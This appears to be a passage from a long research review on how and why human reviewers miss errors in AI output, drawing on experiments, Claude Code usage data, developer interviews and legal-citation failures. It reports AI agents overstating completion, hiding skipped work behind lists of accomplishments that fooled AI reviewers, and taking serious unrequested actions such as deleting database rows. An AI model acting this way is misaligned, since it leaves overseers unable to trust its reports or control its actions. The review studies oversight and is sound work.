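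Finally, the researchers measured how much people would give up to avoid effort. Participants could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or also get an explanation and earn fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount that made the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. A credit was worth at most a tenth of a cent, but the direction of these preferences fits the cost-benefit account.

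These results are evidence against the idea that reviewers can't help trusting a machine. They also weaken the case that task difficulty itself causes reviewers to miss errors, since people caught far more errors on the same mazes when checking took less work.

### Two ways for a check to seem not worth it

The account can be written as a simple rule. A reviewer checks an output when

*p* × *q* × *B* > *c*

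where *p* is how likely the reviewer thinks an error is, *q* is the chance that a check would find it, *B* is what catching it is worth to the reviewer, and *c* is the effort of checking. The economic argument about bonuses rests on the same comparison, but an employer setting a bonus is mostly concerned with *p*. Vasconcelos and colleagues held *p* fixed and varied *c* and *B*.

The inequality can fail because checking takes too much effort or because the expected benefit is too small. Difficult work raises *c* and lowers *q*. In routine work, a check may take seconds and nearly always succeed, but it can still seem like a waste of time to a reviewer who believes that errors almost never happen. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that catching an error is worth $20 to the reviewer.

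| Work | Chance of an error | Chance a check finds it | Expected benefit | Effort of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | 90% | $0.09 | $0.20 | No |
| Moderately difficult | 5% | 80% | $0.80 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Hard | 30% | 20% | $1.20 | $5.00 | No |

A reviewer who followed the rule exactly would miss every error in the routine and hard work and only a fifth of those in between. Real people don't weigh effort so precisely, so their miss rates would vary more smoothly, but they could still be high at both ends and lowest in the middle. The maze results don't rule this out, because the AI was wrong on a fifth of all mazes and a check therefore always had a reasonable chance of finding an error. The study covered only the part of the range where difficulty determines whether people check.

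The two failures would also need different remedies. If catching an error were worth $50 instead of $20, the routine check would become worthwhile, with an expected benefit of 22.5 cents for 20 cents of effort. The hard check would still cost $5 and return an expected $3, so making it worthwhile would take something like the highlighted route.

### What people learn from an AI's errors

Because *p* is the reviewer's belief, it matters how people form it. If people were especially alarmed to see an AI fail at something easy, one discovered error would make them check much more, which might partly correct their neglect of routine work. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this, since people judged a system less accurate when it failed on tasks they considered easy.

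In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try ten times to draw diagrams from written instructions. It failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

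More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid about 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). On a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, errors on easy tasks lowered ratings significantly more than errors on hard ones. So participants may have found it odd that the tool failed at simple diagrams, yet still bid about the same for it.

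The bids also matched the tool's record only loosely. A person who doesn't mind risk should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so the average bids imply that participants expected a 54% success rate after seeing the tool succeed nine times out of ten, and 42% after seeing it succeed five times out of ten. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do that. Still, their expectations differed by only 12 percentage points, while the success rates they saw differed by 40.

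Anthis and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use an AI, not whether they would check its work. They also pointed out every error to participants, which no one does for a reviewer who approves outputs without reading them.

Biswas (2026) builds that problem into a computer simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. Each of 400 simulated users repeatedly chooses whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and verify it. They learn how reliable the AI really is only when they verify. Accepting an answer unchecked leads them to overestimate the AI, so a user who has stopped checking is unlikely to discover that they should start again.

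In the simulation, overreliance rose with difficulty. With a good AI it was 0.03 on easy tasks and 0.12 on hard ones, and with a poor AI it was 0.07 and 0.28. But this measure counts the wrong answers that users accepted unchecked, weighted by severity, as a share of all tasks, so it rises when the AI makes more errors, even if users are no less careful. Biswas also assumes that the effort of verifying is proportional to difficulty, so checking the easiest tasks takes almost none. The model therefore can't produce the tedium that the rival claim is about, and its results on difficulty partly follow from its assumptions.

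In its simulated offices with hard tasks and a poor AI, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when users could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked and this made doing the same more attractive to them. The same mechanism could also apply to easy tasks.

### Hard work also contains more errors

Reviewers of hard work probably also face more errors per output. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes months of using AI agents. The agents often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. This happened mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, and on tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check.

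On big projects, the agents tended to skip the harder parts, where it wasn't immediately clear whether the work was complete. They then wrote a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with tick marks. A reviewer of such work faces more errors than usual and a report that makes them harder to spot. Greenblatt found that these write-ups often fooled separate AI reviewers, occasionally even after he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

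This is one expert's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Greenblatt says he uses AI in an unusual way that probably makes the problem more common and more visible. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks equally demanding for the models of that time, but thought it very likely to persist in work that is very difficult to check.

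When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said right away that it hadn't. Hard tasks can evidently contain errors that are easy to find, and a reviewer who misses one fails in much the same way as someone who approves a routine output without reading it.

Test results also show more errors on harder questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, used the length of a model's reasoning as a rough sign of difficulty. Accuracy was lower on the questions that models reasoned about for longer. The study's main subject, however, was what kind of errors they made. The researchers put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

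error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times has only bias, while one whose wrong answers scatter has mostly variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger versions made less incoherent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger versions' errors were as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy.

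Hägele and colleagues did not study human reviewers, but the pattern they found matters for review. If a model's errors are scattered, running the task several times will produce answers that disagree, so a reviewer can tell there is a problem even if they can't solve the task themselves. Averaging the answers also helps, because variance falls in proportion to the number averaged. Neither method exposes an error that the model makes every time, and on easy questions the errors of the larger models were more often of this kind. Repetition may therefore help least with routine work. But once someone finds a consistent error, they know what to look for in every similar output.

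The study used questions and coding problems with definite right answers. Checking whether repeated attempts agree isn't possible when an agent's action can't be undone, such as deleting a database. Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model's outputs can also stay consistent with each other while gradually drifting from the facts, and still pass standard checks. Kinne founded a company that sells a way to detect this drift, and gives no estimate of how common it is. If it happens, it would be especially hard to notice in familiar work that reviewers have learned to trust.

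If the rival claim is about total missed errors, it requires routine work to have far more outputs than hard work, because hard outputs contain errors more often. Suppose that hard outputs are 30 times as likely to contain an error as routine ones, and that reviewers miss 90% of the errors in hard outputs and 60% of those in routine ones. Routine work would then produce more missed errors only if it had more than 45 times as many outputs (30 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6). An insurer that sends thousands of standard letters for each complicated claim would exceed that ratio, but a research laboratory might not.

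### Where the reviewers themselves are unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence. The system got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. Showing people the system's top two answers made them much more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. The rate at which people adopted wrong answers is similar to the rates at which people missed planted errors in ordinary commands, messages and code, though the tasks are too different to compare closely.

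For some work, it isn't clear what counts as a miss. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgement after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

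This study produced a benchmark that tests how well AI models judge proposals. It includes only 92 pairs, in each of which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that researcher about which was better an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a stricter comparison limited to the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model scored 60% on the benchmark.

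The 77% is better understood as a ceiling on how often experts agree when the choice is fairly clear, because the selection removed most of the doubtful pairs. It is sometimes taken as experts' accuracy at judging safety research, but it measures neither accuracy nor a detection rate. Nobody knew which proposals were better, so a researcher who disagreed with the label had not necessarily made an error.

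Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement that came up in the discussions. In 44% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More time might not have settled those disagreements. But in 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. Specialists doing very difficult review work therefore also made the kind of mistake that people associate with routine work.

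### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied difficulty, error prevalence and volume together while people reviewed AI output. Anthis and colleagues came closest by combining three error rates with two levels of difficulty, but their participants weren't looking for errors, and even the lowest rate was 10%. Visual search research is a partial substitute. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the prevalence effect occurs both in easy searches, such as finding a horizontal line among vertical ones, and in harder searches for letters. Rarity can evidently make people miss targets even when they are easy to recognize.

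A proper test would use outputs of varying difficulty, from ones reviewers could judge at a glance to ones many could not judge correctly. Researchers would vary the share of outputs with errors (say, 1%, 10% or 30%), using the same errors each time, and give some reviewers 20 outputs and others 200. They would record false alarms and whether reviewers opened each output, and pay some reviewers extra for every error they caught. At the end, they would return each output with a missed error to its reviewer and say that something was wrong.

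If reviewers fail often on both the easiest and the hardest tasks, then when only 1% of outputs contain errors, they should leave many easy outputs unread, find most of the errors they missed when shown those outputs again, and do much better with extra pay. On outputs beyond their ability, extra pay should make them look longer without catching many more errors. If the miss rate instead rises steadily with difficulty at every error rate and volume, the claim that oversight fails most in routine, high-volume work could be true only of the total number of missed errors or the harm they cause.

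Such an experiment would need many reviewers if errors were rare. Estimating a miss rate of around 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 errors at each level of difficulty. If each reviewer checked 200 outputs, seven reviewers would see that many errors when 30% of outputs contained one, but at 1% it would take 200 reviewers. Differences between reviewers would increase the number needed in both cases.

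AI reviewers are much cheaper to study than human ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model checked financial summaries drafted by another, some with one wrong figure planted in them. The experimenters could set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it was. But we don't know that a model gets bored by its two-hundredth summary the way a person might, so the results aren't direct evidence about human oversight.

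## Usage records, surveys and reported failures in deployed systems

Records from deployed systems cover real work by people who face consequences for mistakes. These records usually don't include the number of errors that reviewers could have caught, so they are better evidence of how people review than of how often reviewers miss errors.

### Approvals, refusals and rules

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. The August figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

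Many users may well click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if bad requests were rare. In tests for the March report, Anthropic's automated classifier approved 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions and stopped 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands, human testers stopped only 14% of them. The classifier therefore approves more than users do, yet still seems to catch far more bad actions. The comparison is loose, since the three sets of actions differ and some of the 52 were in the test set because an employee had already refused them.

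An approval rate reveals something about missed errors only when errors are more common than refusals. If reviewers refuse a share *r* of requests and a share *p* are bad, then even if every refusal was correct,

miss rate ≥ 1 − *r*/*p*

If reviewers refuse 3% of requests, they must be missing at least 40% of the bad ones when 5% of requests are bad, but could be missing none when 1% are bad. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the share of requests that are bad in ordinary use.

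Users treat Claude Code's plans very differently from its commands, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic. This is some evidence that people don't simply defer to the machine, and it fits the claim that review is weakest where requests are frequent and repetitive. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because plans and commands differ in other ways. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted, while judging a shell command may require knowing which files or servers it will affect.

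Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another design, forgot to mention a requirement or changed their mind. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described planning as a negotiation, in which they asked the agent why it had proposed two classes or told it which of several workable approaches to take. This kind of ordinary collaboration probably accounts for some of the 39%. If a fifth of plans had serious flaws, users could reject 39% of all plans and still approve most of the flawed ones.

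Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs in languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can issue almost any command. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

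Writing a rule is a deliberate choice, so these figures are better evidence that people find reviewing not worth the trouble than the approval rate is. The choice can be reasonable, for example when someone runs the agent on a disposable copy of a project and has little to lose. But a dangerous command that a rule lets through never reaches a reviewer, so the approval rate doesn't count it. Measuring only the prompts that people answered would make oversight look more complete than it is.

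### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harmful action counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity the company tested.

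The safety systems flagged these sessions because something in them looked suspicious, so harm should be much more common among them than in general use. Neither percentage therefore estimates the chance that an ordinary session goes badly wrong.

The ratio between the two percentages is also uncertain, because the flagging may have worked differently for each kind of session. Suppose that each mode had the same number of sessions, including 10 seriously harmful ones. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, even though the risk per session was the same. This could happen if, for example, an attempted deletion raised a flag even when the classifier had blocked it. The bias could equally be in the opposite direction. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions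 flagged or the total number in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, since automated review did not become the default until August. People may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. Or they may have been more cautious, in which case the comparison understates the advantage of automated review.

In a manually approved session, the user may have seen and approved a harmful action, or a broad rule may have let it through unseen. Nearly half of users had such rules. The published figures don't separate the two cases or show whether a competent user would have recognised the danger from the prompt, which also limits what they can show about where human oversight fails. But manual approval apparently lets serious harm through on real projects too, which makes it hard to argue that the 910 testers who approved a planted command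 failed only because nothing of theirs was at stake.

### What developers check closely, and what they trust

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give some idea of when people check AI output closely. One developer read and approved every line of agent-written code for "serious software engineering", because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another applied a stricter standard to the agent's changes to an established codebase than to a colleague's. Both were experienced and doing familiar work, but they still checked the agent's output carefully.

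More often, the developers described shortcuts. They read test results instead of code, or skimmed the names of new functions and the agent's summary of its changes. One said critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", and another cited the volume of code. Both explanations fit the version of the rival claim in which overload causes the failures.

But the developers also relaxed their oversight where they were least able to judge the code. One said that when an agent used an unfamiliar software library, they usually had to trust it. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". That review might have been routine for an experienced Go programmer, but it was hard for this developer, whose close reading could not make up for not knowing the language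 well.

A third developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their reports agreed. This check is sensible when the agents make different mistakes, but it gives false reassurance when they make the same one.

Dhanorkar and colleagues treat this trust in unfamiliar territory, like the other shortcuts, as an adaptation to systems too fast and complex to follow completely. Separating it from the others helps in working out where failures occur, because a developer who skims familiar code could find more errors by slowing down, while one who trusts an agent about an unfamiliar library would first have to learn the library. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, show that developers do both, but not which lets more errors through. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and the researchers suggest this is why the developers rarely felt a need to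 watch the agents work.

Researchers have directly observed a few errors. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do everyday scientific tasks. In one task, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a light switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies.

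The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the range the laboratory had set as correct, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer. The same method could have given a badly wrong result with another fly or another batch.

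The task was easy, and any of the scientists could have explained why one fly can't represent a group. Checking the output more carefully would not have revealed the defect, because the output was right. Someone had to look for the defect in the procedure.

The same laboratory described an error that is even harder to see. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, which many scientists also use, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment of the fly's movement. The team's lead researcher relied on quick visual checks, such as whether the left and right legs of a walking fly alternated on a graph. Such a check catches gross errors but would miss this one, because the legs would still alternate if the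 labels were one frame out.

Checking how an AI system reached its answer can take a lot of work even when the task is simple. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A person can check the two-city answer with a map and a list of presidents, but auditing how the agents found it takes about as long as reading a research paper.

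Passi and Singh argue from cases like these that failure is a normal part of using agents, and that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The cases show how errors escape notice, but they don't measure complacency. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which argues that oversight wears down the overseer, so the agreement among the three publications is less independent than it might appear.

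### How much organisations rely on people

Companies that deploy agents appear to rely heavily on human checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in live or pilot use. They report that 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation.

Only 31 respondents answered the question, so the 74% figure represents about 23 systems. Respondents could select more than one method, and 52% selected evaluation by another AI model. The answers therefore show that most of these systems use human evaluation, but not that they use it *primarily*. Human evaluation could also mean either that experts help to test a system during development or that they approve its actions in daily use, and only the second is oversight in the sense used here.

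Of 60 systems in the survey, 68% ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47% for fewer than five. Short runs give people more chances to stop an error, but also more requests to answer. Pan and colleagues see the frequent stops as a deliberate way to keep unreliable systems safe to use, but they don't report how many errors people caught.

Some of the interviewed teams collect information that could help answer that question. They have an AI model score its confidence in each output, then send experts the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors that the confidence scores missed. Without it, a team may not learn of a mistake for a long time. One insurance team heard about errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

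The interviews also suggest that harder tasks get more human attention, at least in these companies. Several teams found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, and they often added human verification in response. If this is typical, complex outputs contain more errors but also get more human review. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks, between April and November 2025, so the sample may overrepresent careful teams.

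### Less human review at AI laboratories

Some staff at leading AI laboratories say they have largely stopped reading the code that AI writes for them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, describes asking one AI to read another's output and recalls that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a workflow at Anthropic in which automated checks review the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions.

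These are statements by a few people, some made in passing. They are better evidence of a decline in reading than of how much damage results from it. A laboratory that replaces a tired human reader with a good automated one may catch more errors than before.

Bodkin and colleagues analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period than in the earlier one. Excluding a small group of accounts that submit changes by the hundred, about 80% of changes with no detected use of AI received a formal review from someone other than their author, the same as in 2024. The review rate for changes known to involve AI was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis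 gave each contributor equal weight.

The amount reviewers wrote changed more. Comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for those with it. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and receives the same number of comments, the rate per line drops to about 35% of what it was. The decline is therefore consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code, though the two figures come from somewhat different groups of changes.

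If so, counting reviews would have missed the problem, because the share of changes with a reviewer's approval hardly moved. This is probably the best field evidence for the overload version of the rival claim. But comments per thousand lines may instead have fallen because automated tools removed the small faults that human reviewers used to comment on.

People reviewed a much smaller share of the changes from the 42 highest-volume accounts, which each submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, mostly by automated means. That share was only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to around 40%. Some of these changes may be trivial, such as automatic updates of version numbers, and the data include none of the laboratories' internal code.

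### What people say about their own thinking

In a 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when they used generative AI at work. According to the summary in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes how the respondents' effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them.

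Lee and colleagues are particularly concerned that users may simply rely on the AI in routine or lower-stakes tasks, which is close to the rival claim. But if low self-confidence leads people to question AI less, as the result about self-confidence suggests, oversight also suffers in difficult or unfamiliar work, where people tend to be least sure of themselves. The developer who trusted an agent about an unfamiliar library is an example.

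Neither association shows what causes what. People may think less because they are confident in the AI, or they may have become confident after checking its work many times and finding it sound. Thinking less may also be appropriate, rather than a failure of oversight, when the AI is reliable and a mistake would be harmless, as when someone accepts a suggested meeting title.

Surveys like this can show what people believe they do and why they say they do it, which usage logs can't. People can also report knowingly skipping checks, and there is little reason to doubt them, since the admission is mildly embarrassing.

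Reviewers can't report errors they never noticed, so surveying them can't measure their miss rate. Their sense of having been careful is also a poor guide. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who missed a silent defect were nearly as confident as those who fixed it. To find out whether the workers in Lee's survey were right to think less about some tasks, someone would have to recheck the work.

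### Invented citations in court

Reported failures at least involve an error that someone has found. In April 2026, the prominent Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted legal authorities, and the firm attributed some of these errors to AI. Particle.news' *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Bankruptcy Filing* puts the total at roughly 40 problems.

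Opposing lawyers found hallucinated material in a Sullivan & Cromwell court filing that at least two of the firm's own checks should have stopped. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports a letter in which Andrew Dietderich, a partner, told the judge that the firm had comprehensive policies and training on the use of AI. Those who prepared the motion did not follow the AI rules or the required citation checks. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review before filing also missed the errors.

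Checking whether a cited case exists is a clear example of routine legal work. Lawyers do it constantly, it takes minutes, and a competent lawyer will nearly always get it right. Opposing lawyers had a reason to check, since an invented case would embarrass the firm that cited it. The firm's own reviewers may have assumed that someone had already checked. The filing was also an emergency motion, which suggests haste more than boredom, though that is a guess from the type of document.

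Another recent case involved haste. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief that reached a Delaware lawyer at the last minute and contained AI-generated authorities. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules, but fined only the two besides the Delaware lawyer.

Such errors were probably not rare in the material the lawyers started from. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools produced false or unsupported material at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools may have improved since. But at similar rates, a lawyer who regularly checked citations would have found false ones often enough to stay wary. The failures therefore seem to come more from people not checking than from the prevalence effect.

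Some citation errors are harder to detect than others. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who had not verified an AI tool's citations. After opponents complained of invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A search will reveal an invented case, but someone has to read and understand a real case to find that it doesn't support an argument.

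Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, reported that the total had tripled to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, and that 1,492 of those decisions were American.

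Only some of these cases are failures of professional review. Of the 50 most recent cases that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. A person without legal training may not know how to check a citation, so even this task may be hard for them. In one of the remaining cases, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In a Georgia case, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI, and the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order.

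### Seconds per claim, and a report nobody checked

The best-known example of high-volume review in name only predates most current AI. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected certain claims. Software checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

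Regulators told the reporters that such doctors are supposed to examine patient records and use their medical judgement. At 1.2 seconds per claim, they can't have opened the records. All 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and applied only after patients had received treatment. It has also said that the software is simple sorting technology, not AI.

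The Cigna case is still relevant because, as in much AI review, a system proposes a decision and a qualified person signs it. Inattention is a poor explanation here, because the company had designed a review step that did not require doctors to examine the files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that they could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds, which was possible only because the process let them sign in batches. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong, and a doctor who examined every file might have agreed with most of them.

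In the third case, from 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Australian government's automated system for penalising welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay part of its fee. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used a generative AI system.

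The people at Deloitte who wrote the report and those who approved it should have checked the references, and the government department could also have checked them before publication. Evidently none of them looked up every source. Rudge noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. A reader from another field might have missed the error. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, so the known harm was mainly to public money and trust.

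### Why reported cases can't give a rate

In all three cases, competent people could have done the check that failed, and in at least two of them it would have been quick. It is tempting to conclude that routine checking is where oversight fails most. But an error has to pass through several stages to become a reported case:

reported failures = errors missed × share later discovered × share of those reported

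The share of missed errors that others later discover and report can differ enormously between kinds of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers miss 80 errors in routine work and 200 in hard cases. If half of the routine errors are later discovered and reported, but only 5% of the hard ones, the public record will contain 40 routine failures and 10 hard ones. Routine failures would then appear four times as common as hard ones, although reviewers missed two and a half times as many errors in the hard cases.

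False court citations are unusually easy to discover. Opponents gain by finding them, a search of court records can settle whether a case exists, and a judge may write a public decision about them. Charlotin's database includes only cases that a court has addressed, so it omits false citations that lawyers corrected before anyone noticed and those that nobody checked. Social Science Space points out that the known cases are a tiny share of all litigation, and probably would be even if the undetected ones were included. Measuring the true rate would require checking the citations in a random sample of filings. The database could be growing because AI use has increased, more opponents check citations or more judges write about the problem, even if lawyers are as careful as before.

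Few of these advantages apply to errors in difficult work. If an AI system misjudges which of two legal strategies is better, or draws the wrong conclusion from ambiguous scientific data, there may be no record to check it against. The reviewer who approved it couldn't see the error, and most later readers can't either. Those who disagree may treat it as a difference of professional opinion, as the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often did with research proposals. If the decision turns out badly, people may blame luck, and the error may never be reported as an incident.

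Many routine errors also stay hidden. ProPublica reported that Cigna, according to its internal documents, expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a denial. When a patient pays a small, wrongly denied bill without complaint, there is no sign of the mistake. Frequent low-value errors may therefore be as badly undercounted as subtle ones, and the reported cases can't show which group is larger.

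## Trials of ways to keep reviewers effective

A trial of a remedy also tests why reviewers miss errors. If they miss errors because errors are rare or because their attention lapses, they should catch a larger share of them when errors become more common or when there is less to read. If the work is too difficult for them, neither change should help much.

Researchers have tested several remedies with people, including making errors more frequent, scheduling regular breaks, and using AI scores to decide which cases get a second reader. Other proposals remain untested. The most detailed plan for capping the volume of submissions rests on a simulation, and no AI laboratory has reported trying comprehension audits, in which staff explain AI-written work to an independent examiner. Bonuses could in theory keep reviewers vigilant, but the bonus needed grows without limit as errors become rarer.

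### Showing reviewers more errors

After their analysis of student panels, Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blasts". Two thirds of the images represented ordinary unlabelled work. Blasts made up 20% of these, and participants were never told whether they had judged them correctly. For the remaining third, the app revealed the right answer after each judgement and used the results to rank participants. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.

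Participants whose feedback was half blasts missed fewer of the blasts in the unlabelled images, although blasts were equally common in those images for everyone. They also raised more false alarms, so their errors were more evenly split between misses and false alarms. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern when people lower their threshold for reporting, so the result doesn't show that anyone looked more carefully. It is good evidence that people miss rare things partly because of what experience has taught them to expect.

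The experiment also varied how people answered. Some participants said yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast. The researchers then corrected these probabilities with a standard formula:

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one. The images with known answers determine *α* and *β*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 1.7, for example, a stated 35% becomes about 75%. The researchers applied the correction to each person's answers. In one version, they then applied it again to the average of nine people's answers. The table gives the results for participants whose feedback was 20% blasts.

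| Source of the label | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's probability, corrected for that person | 58% | About 3% |
| Majority of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% | Under 3% |
| Average of nine individually corrected probabilities | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, corrected again for the group | About 9% | About 3% |

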